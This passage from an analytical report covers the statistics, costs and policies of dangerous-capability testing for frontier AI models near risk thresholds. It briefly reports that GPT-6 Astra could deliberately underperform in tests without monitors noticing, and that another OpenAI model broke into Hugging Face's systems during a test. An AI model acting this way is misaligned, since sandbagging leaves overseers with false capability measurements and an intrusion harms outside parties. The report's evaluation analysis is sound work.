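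Σ price/gap²

Suppose each trial of the capability with the 15-point gap is a network attack that costs $168, while each trial of the other three costs $1. That capability, the easiest of the four, then accounts for 1.5% of the trials but 71% of the spending.

A test that costs more per trial can also be the cheaper way to reach a verdict. If a model is 2 points below the threshold on a test that costs $1 per trial, and 10 points below it on a test of the same danger that costs $20 per trial, the first test needs about 2,500 trials, for a total of $2,500, and the second needs about 100, for a total of $2,000.

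### Correcting for several tests

For ten capabilities, the Bonferroni correction lowers α from 5% to 0.5%. This raises the evidence that a sequential test must collect from 3.0 to 5.3, so each capability takes about 1.8 times as many trials. In a fixed-size test with an 80% chance of clearance, the factor is about 1.9. Correcting for a hundred capabilities would multiply the trials per capability by only about 2.5 in a sequential test, while halving the gap between a model's risk and the threshold multiplies them by four.

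Correcting α for multiple tests makes sense if each capability has its own safeguards and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly omitting any of them. If the developer clears a model only when it passes all ten tests, α needs no correction, because a model that has reached the threshold on one capability can be wrongly cleared only if it passes that capability's test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

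False alarms then become the problem, because a safe model with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires a pass rate of about 98% on each test, which takes about 2.2 times as many trials.

### Repeated checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through its training. A developer that may release whichever checkpoint passes has to divide α by the number of checkpoints, just as it would for several capabilities. If the number isn't known in advance, the developer can give the k-th checkpoint a limit of α/(k(k+1)), because these limits never add up to more than α. Testing the tenth checkpoint then takes about 2.6 times as many trials as a single test with the same gap.

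Evaluators can't pool trials from different checkpoints because the model's success rate changes as it learns. As the rate rises towards the threshold, each test also needs more trials, from 32 at 5% to about 9,770 at 19% in the worked example. At most one checkpoint falls within two points of the threshold if the success rate rises by five points between checkpoints, but four or five do if it rises by one point. Once a checkpoint is that close, the developer can save money by adding the safeguards and keeping them for the rest of the training run.

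Testing many checkpoints is expensive even without borderline cases. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of Pythia, a family of 16 small language models with 154 published checkpoints each. Running a standard set of tests on all 2,464 checkpoints could cost more than training the models.

### A stream of models with unknown gaps

An evaluation team that expects a series of models has to set its budget before it knows any of the gaps. Suppose the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 20 points and each model takes 1/gap² trials. Most models would need few trials, but the average would be infinite because the rare models with tiny gaps need so many. No fixed budget per model would therefore be enough in the long run.

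The team can avoid this by capping the number of trials in each test and recording the models closest to the threshold as unresolved. If the cap corresponds to a gap of g from the threshold, written as a fraction, the average is 10/g − 25 trials per test.

| Smallest gap to resolve | Share of models left unresolved | Average trials per model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10% | 475 | 2,500 |
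| 1 point | 5% | 975 | 10,000 |

Halving the smallest gap doubles the average number of trials but quadruples the worst-case number. In both rows, slightly more than half of all trials go to models that end up unresolved, so rules for giving up early are especially valuable here.

A team that tests 20 models with a 2-point limit would need 9,500 trials on average and 50,000 at worst. If the models are unrelated, they are unlikely to all be borderline at once, so a shared budget of 16,000 trials would be enough about 19 times in 20. Successive models from the same developer may approach the threshold together, and the team would then need a larger budget.

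### Stopping when an estimate is precise

AISI released a tool in 2026, optstop, that moves trials to where uncertainty remains. *Knowing When to Stop*, the accompanying paper by AISI's Toby Pilditch, describes two stopping rules:

- **Precision:** stop when the credible interval, the range that probably contains the true success rate, is narrow enough. By default, this is a 97% interval less than five points wide.
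- **Stabilisation:** stop when the interval has almost ceased to narrow, so that more trials would add little.

The tool applies these rules to repeated runs of one task and to groups of tasks. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it requires the interval to be five times narrower than the usual target.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials. It would have saved 57 to 97% of the trials, and the scores changed by an average of only 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. With pass-or-fail scoring, it would have saved 59 to 84%. The guard had no effect on these results, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested the guard separately.

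These savings come from measuring a score, and neither rule considers how far that score is from a threshold. With independent trials, a model at 5% needs about 360 trials to get a narrow enough interval, although a test planned only to show that it is below a 20% threshold needs 32. Testing a model at 19% would stop after about 1,160 trials with an interval from roughly 16.5% to 21.5%, which includes the threshold and so doesn't establish which side the model is on.

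The intervals also don't guarantee a 5% limit on false clearances. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Evaluators can try optstop without risk in "shadow mode", where the full evaluation runs as planned and the tool only reports when it would have stopped.

### What evaluations cost

Most published prices are for general tests of AI agents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that some models cost thousands of dollars to run on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through a related test with images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that 242 passes through various agent benchmarks cost about $46,000, or $190 each.

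The price of a single trial matters more when testing against a threshold. The table shows that price and what it would cost to clear a model at 10% or 18% against a 20% threshold. The trial prices are totals from Hugging Face's figures divided by the number of tasks, except for Zero Energy, where the price is the median Constantin reported for a successful run.

| Test | Price per trial | 10-point gap (83 trials) | 2-point gap (2,410 trials) |
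|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, average over nine benchmarks | $1.84 | $150 | $4,400 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, most expensive set-up | $32 | $2,700 | $77,000 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | $73 | $6,100 | $177,000 |
| Zero Energy (simulated company network) | $168 | $13,900 | $405,000 |
| PaperBench (replicating research papers) | $475 | $39,000 | $1.1 million |

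Spending more per trial doesn't always reveal more capability. On a web-browsing test, one set-up cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while another, with a different model, cost $171 and succeeded 42% of the time. Hugging Face also complains that developers, auditors and academics pay separately for overlapping tests because they publish only summary scores. If a developer and a government institute each run 400 comparable trials on the same model and share the individual results, both can use all 800.

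### Screening in stages

Evaluators can run cheap automated tests on every model and reserve expensive ones for models that come close to the threshold. Researchers already rank models this way with Flash-HELM, which tests all candidates coarsely, then uses most of the computing time on the best. Hugging Face reports that cutting the computation for the underlying benchmark 100- to 200-fold barely changed the ranking. For agents, the comparable reduction is only 2- to 3.5-fold.

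*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) tested successive halving, which gives every candidate a few trials, then repeatedly drops the weaker half and gives the rest more trials. On SWE-bench, the method met its target for choosing an agent at 6.6% of the full cost. Even complete results left many close cases unsettled. Across seven benchmarks, 27 of 35 steps between agents with the best trade-offs of accuracy and cost were statistically unresolved.

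Some shortcuts that work for rankings don't work for thresholds. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty can preserve the order of the models while changing all their success rates, so a 20% threshold would no longer mean the same thing. The cost also doesn't fall in proportion to the number of tasks. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a fifth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost between $41 and $80, or 18 to 36% of the full price of about $225.

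A screen for dangerous capabilities could work as follows:

1. Run 50 automated trials and clear the model if it succeeds at most three times. A model at 20% passes about 0.6% of the time, and one at 5% passes 76% of the time.
2. Otherwise, run 400 new trials and clear the model if it succeeds at most 66 times.
3. If the result is still unresolved, apply the safeguards, or pay for expert testing or a trial with human participants.

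The total chance of a false clearance in the two automated stages is just under 5%. A model at 5% needs about 146 trials on average instead of 400. If expert testing cost $200,000 per model and the automated stages cleared seven models out of ten, the bill for experts would fall from $2 million to $600,000. Prices for expert work are harder to find than prices for automated runs. Hugging Face notes that 71 attempts by human experts made one research benchmark much more expensive, but gives no figure.

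AISI found that low token limits understate what agents can do, so a first stage with such a limit could clear models that the later stages are meant to catch. Evaluators should instead save money at that stage by running fewer trials.

### Thin and late testing

Putting most of the budget into today's borderline capability leaves little for capabilities that later models may acquire. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) examine this problem with a theoretical model in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangers on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and assume that tests never raise a false alarm. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which depends on how thoroughly evaluators test for dangers of that severity. The chance of missing a threshold crossing falls exponentially as the total detection rate between the threshold and the AI system's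 true level rises.

The comparison is between a strong testing programme and one whose detection rate is a quarter as high. If both test evenly across the scale, even the weak programme has less than a 10% chance of never detecting that systems have crossed the threshold. If testing becomes very thin above level 6, this chance rises to about 40%, compared with about 10% for the strong programme. When the weak programme does detect the crossing, systems are on average about 1.3 levels past the threshold. If the threshold lies above the well-tested range, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

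If evaluators test almost entirely for more severe dangers and neglect the range just above the threshold, they may eventually detect the crossing, but about one level later than with even testing. Bova and colleagues chose all these numbers for illustration. They say that detection rates are difficult to infer from real evaluations and that some of their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

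One recommendation is to divide each period's budget between tests near the current level of capability and tests for more severe dangers. The thresholding algorithm doesn't do this, since it uses data only from the model under test. In the example with four capabilities, it would allocate 44 of 3,000 trials to the capability with the 15-point gap, even if the next model were likely to cross that capability's threshold. A developer can set aside a fixed share of the budget for building and running harder tests, and use the algorithm to divide the rest.

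## How developers and rules treat models near a threshold

In the best-documented cases of models near a threshold, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards while it was still unclear which side the model was on, rather than running thousands of trials to find out. Most of the doubt came from vaguely worded thresholds and slow studies, which the formulas for how many trials are needed don't cover. Sampling error mattered most in an experiment with human participants.

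### Anthropic's test of distance

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections against misuse and theft at ASL-3 than at ASL-2. It also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the model under test and the threshold, so that a somewhat larger model would not cross it unnoticed.

When a buffer is defined by training scale, its width in percentage points depends on how fast the model's success rate grows with scale. Suppose the success rate on a dangerous task rises by five points whenever the scale of training doubles. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, so the buffer below a 20% threshold would be about 13 points wide. If the rate rises by one point per doubling, the buffer would be about 2.6 points wide. Anthropic therefore had to forecast this growth to set the buffer. Anthropic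 (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it relied on rough predictions instead.

The second version, from October 2024, dropped the number and replaced fixed tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how wide a buffer should be. The new wording suited clearly safe models but gave little help with models near a threshold, because it set neither a distance nor a level of confidence. Two reviewers could agree that a model's success rate is 15% and still disagree about whether that is sufficiently far from 20%.

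### The zone of ambiguity

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led that version of the policy, explains that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, he writes, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run. Passing them is weak evidence of danger, and repeating them wouldn't show what the scores mean for work in a laboratory.

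Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required such a report only for models above the threshold.

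### A wet-lab trial overtaken by new models

Anthropic also supported what it calls "an extensive wet-lab trial", an experiment in a physical laboratory, but says the results remain ambiguous. It does not name the trial. The most likely candidate is the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which describes it as the largest of its kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, paid for part of that trial. The match is not certain, because Karnofsky called the results of Anthropic's trial "forthcoming" six days after the paper's date.

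Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three of their five tasks together modelled virus production: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The table gives the share who completed each task, using rounded figures from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

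| Task | AI models and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed all three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If a policy set its threshold at a tripling of a novice's chances, this result would clear the models, but it would not settle whether they crossed a threshold set at a doubling.

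Sampling error caused much of this uncertainty. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, for which 75 people per group would have been enough. Both rates were far lower. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Two more completions in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

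The researchers' later analysis of all five tasks together suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

A larger trial would have narrowed these ranges, but only for the models of mid-2025. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to METR (2026). Participants received two new models during the trial, one only in the last week. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

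The trial may also have understated how much the models could help a more skilled user. For example, about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though pictures of cells or equipment can help a model find a mistake. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a much larger effect on computer-based biology tasks, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). That result is statistically clear, but the tasks are easier than laboratory work.

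METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests predict real results, while still running the quick tests on each release. This assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after release if a trial finds danger, but a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can't recall them.

### What version 3 changed

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Evaluators therefore no longer have to decide whether a new model is just above or just below the ASL-3 threshold before those protections apply.

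For more dangerous capabilities, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this standard unless its competitors do or it has a clear lead. It also dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) rates the danger from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A verdict of "above" or "below" a threshold could not express this. The report rates the risk from automated research as "very low", but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support that rating.

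Anthropic has since rewritten two thresholds. In February, the threshold for automated AI research referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes, and conceded that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". Rewording a threshold in this way can move an unchanged model from one side of it to the other. In May, Anthropic narrowed the threshold for novel weapons to models that can replace scarce human expertise.

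Anthropic activated part of the policy in November 2026, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI decided much faster, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor all use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

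By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While working on these, the model found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it built a complete attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer. It built another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

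These are proofs by example, and repeating them hundreds of times would have added little. It remained unclear how to apply the threshold's wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems". A browser and an operating system are clearly important, but OpenAI had to judge whether attacks on them showed that Astra could attack many systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, shows how much room there was for judgement. On attacks against real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of Hard challenges, up from 17% for its predecessor, but no Elite ones.

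OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after saying that it could not rule out the Critical level. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks, but that was because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

Three months after the release, AISI published its results on Zero Energy, where both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Even if we count that run as a failure, the model succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 66%. The remaining doubts are about the test, because the network had no active defenders and a set-up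 error gave the models extra access at the start.

### Alert thresholds, safety margins and numerical limits

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, evaluators set an "alert threshold" below each level of dangerous capability to warn that a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. The company judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level, but sped up its work on safeguards.

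The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment and safeguards that work less well than expected. Running more trials can't remove these sources of error, and developers still need to allow for sampling error as well. The code doesn't set a size for the margin.

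xAI's limit of fewer than 1 in 20 answers to restricted questions looks more precise. If the observed rate alone decides, however, a system that answers exactly 5% of such questions will pass about half the time. To keep that chance to 5%, evaluators would need at least 59 questions, all of which the system refuses. A system with a true rate of 2% would need about 250 questions for an 80% chance of passing, and one at 4% about 2,700. A numerical threshold makes this calculation possible, but evaluators still have to choose the error rates and the number of questions.

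### Safeguards by default

When Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 could not tell whether a model had reached a threshold, both treated it as if it might have. This caution burdens the developer and its users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring Astra whenever customers use it with tools. The company also warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. METR estimates that recent filters for questions about weapons took teams of engineers months to build, and urges developers to start building such safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

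Applying safeguards by default can also fail in practice if they don't cover every platform. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

Anthropic says it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost. For the next levels, however, Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect a model against theft by states within about two years, except by pausing development or restricting the company's work to a similar effect. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could have seriously damaged the company, and he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic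 to make unreasonable decisions.

The cost curve helps to explain this pressure. At $100 per trial, if a false alarm cost $1 billion instead of $10 million, for example because it meant a pause, the smallest gap worth testing would fall from about 0.3 points to 0.03. Errors from the choice of tasks, grading and elicitation are usually much larger than that, so no number of trials could settle a case that close. The developer would then have a strong reason to dispute what the results mean. A default is easiest to keep when the safeguards cost so little that a false alarm is not worth disputing.

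Applying safeguards by default also does more to settle the developer's own decision than to convince the public that a model is dangerous. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". Karnofsky fears that a company that paused on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm. Once safeguards are in place, a developer also gains less from finding out whether they were necessary, although OpenAI kept testing Astra and had an answer within a month.

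### Buffers and graded levels

A buffer moves the close cases, which are expensive to test, to a lower line, so how much developers resist it depends on what crossing that line triggers. If a model at 15% needs every safeguard required at 20%, a developer has the same reason to fight for clearance at 15% as it had at 20%. If reaching 15% only means more frequent tests and faster preparation, as with Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, a false alarm burdens the developer much less and fewer trials are worth running.

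Graded levels use several thresholds instead of one. Suppose models' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 40%. With a single threshold at 20%, one model in ten is within two percentage points of it. With thresholds at 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%, four in ten are that close to a threshold. Evaluators would have more borderline cases, but a wrong verdict would matter less if each threshold added only a quarter of the safeguards.

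OpenAI's experience supports using several levels. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and strengthened its safeguards with each later release, so it already had safeguards to build on when Astra reached Critical. It also gave users different levels of access. At release, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future safety levels was "overly rigid", and replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with one very high one. In its current policy, it still says that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements. These would give outsiders some warning before a model reaches the level that requires extremely expensive safeguards.

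### Keeping a model under the line

A threshold with burdensome consequences gives developers a reason to keep a model just below it. If a developer makes the model less capable by removing dangerous material from its training data, the policy has worked. But a developer can also lower only the measured success rate, by giving the model too few tokens or poor tools in the test, which leaves the public exposed to a risk that the test doesn't show.

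A developer can also stop training when the model reaches 15%, and would then have an 82% chance of passing the test of 400 trials described earlier. This is legitimate if 15% reflects what the model can actually do. But users may later find better prompts and tools that take the same model past 20%. A buffer below the threshold helps only if it is larger than this improvement.

The model itself may also cause false low scores. When OpenAI's researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it. But OpenAI found that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

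Independent testers have less reason than developers do to produce a low score, but they need access and time. AISI and Irregular both tested Astra, and AISI tested it with the model's cyber safeguards off. A policy could require that kind of test before a developer may record a model as below a threshold. The developer would face a delay and probably have to pay a fee, but it would have less control over the quality of the elicitation.

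### Stated error rates and minimum trial counts

Neither Anthropic's "strong argument" nor OpenAI's definition of Critical specifies an acceptable chance of a wrong verdict, so a developer can decide after seeing the results how much doubt to accept. Setting that chance, α, in advance prevents this. The burden falls mainly on developers of borderline models, who have to run more trials or accept safeguards.

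Anthropic's objection to fixed tests also applies here, because the most accurate tests change often and an error rate written for an old test may be a poor guide to current dangers. A policy can address this by fixing the error rate and letting evaluators choose the test before they see the results. An error rate also doesn't show whether the test tracks the danger, and solving that problem requires better tests.

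The wet-lab trial shows that researchers can commit to their methods in advance even on a subject this difficult. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the participants started work, and their analysis plan before learning who had been in which group. Experts also recorded their predictions, which METR found helpful because the result then showed how far they had overestimated the effect of AI. But nobody had said beforehand how large an increase in success would require safeguards, so an interval from 0.24 to 2.62 could not settle whether they were needed.

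A minimum number of trials protects mainly against weak testing, so it matters most under policies that require evaluators to show that a model is dangerous. But applying the minimum to every model would waste money on clear cases. On Zero Energy, 400 trials at $168 each would cost about $67,000, while 12 runs, which were enough to show what GPT-6.2 Astra could do, would cost about $2,000. A better rule would require the minimum only before evaluators declare a model below the threshold, and let them declare it above as soon as they have enough evidence.

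Even a well-planned minimum sample size can turn out too small, as 75 people per group did in the wet-lab trial. A policy can avoid this by stating the smallest difference a test must be able to detect. Evaluators would then have to enlarge the test, under a rule set in advance, if success turned out to be rarer than expected. The test also needs a minimum number of different tasks, since a developer could otherwise reach any trial count by repeating a few.

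Anthropic's first policy required a full round of evaluations every three months, and the company found that this left its teams less time to improve their methods. When it extended the interval to six months in 2024, it also disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

### Less reliance on thresholds

The third version of Anthropic's policy makes less depend on whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold. Anthropic's risk reports still discuss that question, but crossing the threshold for automated AI research no longer implies a pause. It can instead lead to outside review if Anthropic has withheld important information from the public version of the report. Karnofsky argues that a company can assess risk honestly more easily when it doesn't face an unreasonable penalty for reaching a particular conclusion.

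In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept much of this argument. They say that under the old policy, a company that wanted to continue could have used an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors were less careful. That would have encouraged it to understate how much risk it was adding. They think it is better to be open about the limits of a promise than to leave in place one that the company won't follow.

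Williams and Freund also see drawbacks. Without the commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and disclosing those risks in a report will attract less attention than a pause would have. Other companies may weaken their own promises without publishing more information in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress, which Williams and Freund compare to grading its own homework. The developer's added flexibility therefore leaves the public with more of the risk of a wrong judgement.

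Under this system, outsiders can say that an argument is too weak, as METR did about the February report, but the company decides whether to act on the criticism. Risk reports can at least record gradual changes. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Under a policy with one threshold, such a change might have gone unrecorded until a model crossed the threshold.

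Firm thresholds may offer less protection than they seem to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects Anthropic or another leading developer to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that models are approaching or reaching its Critical levels. Some revision is reasonable, since much of the framework dates from 2023. But if a developer revises a threshold while a model is close to it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer is correcting a mistake or avoiding the threshold's requirements. If the developer published its verdict under both the old and the new wording, they could see whether the change affected the result.

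A company can also hold back models without deciding whether they cross a threshold. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes principles for legislation. A company that pauses voluntarily does not have to classify a borderline model, but it can also decide when to end the pause.
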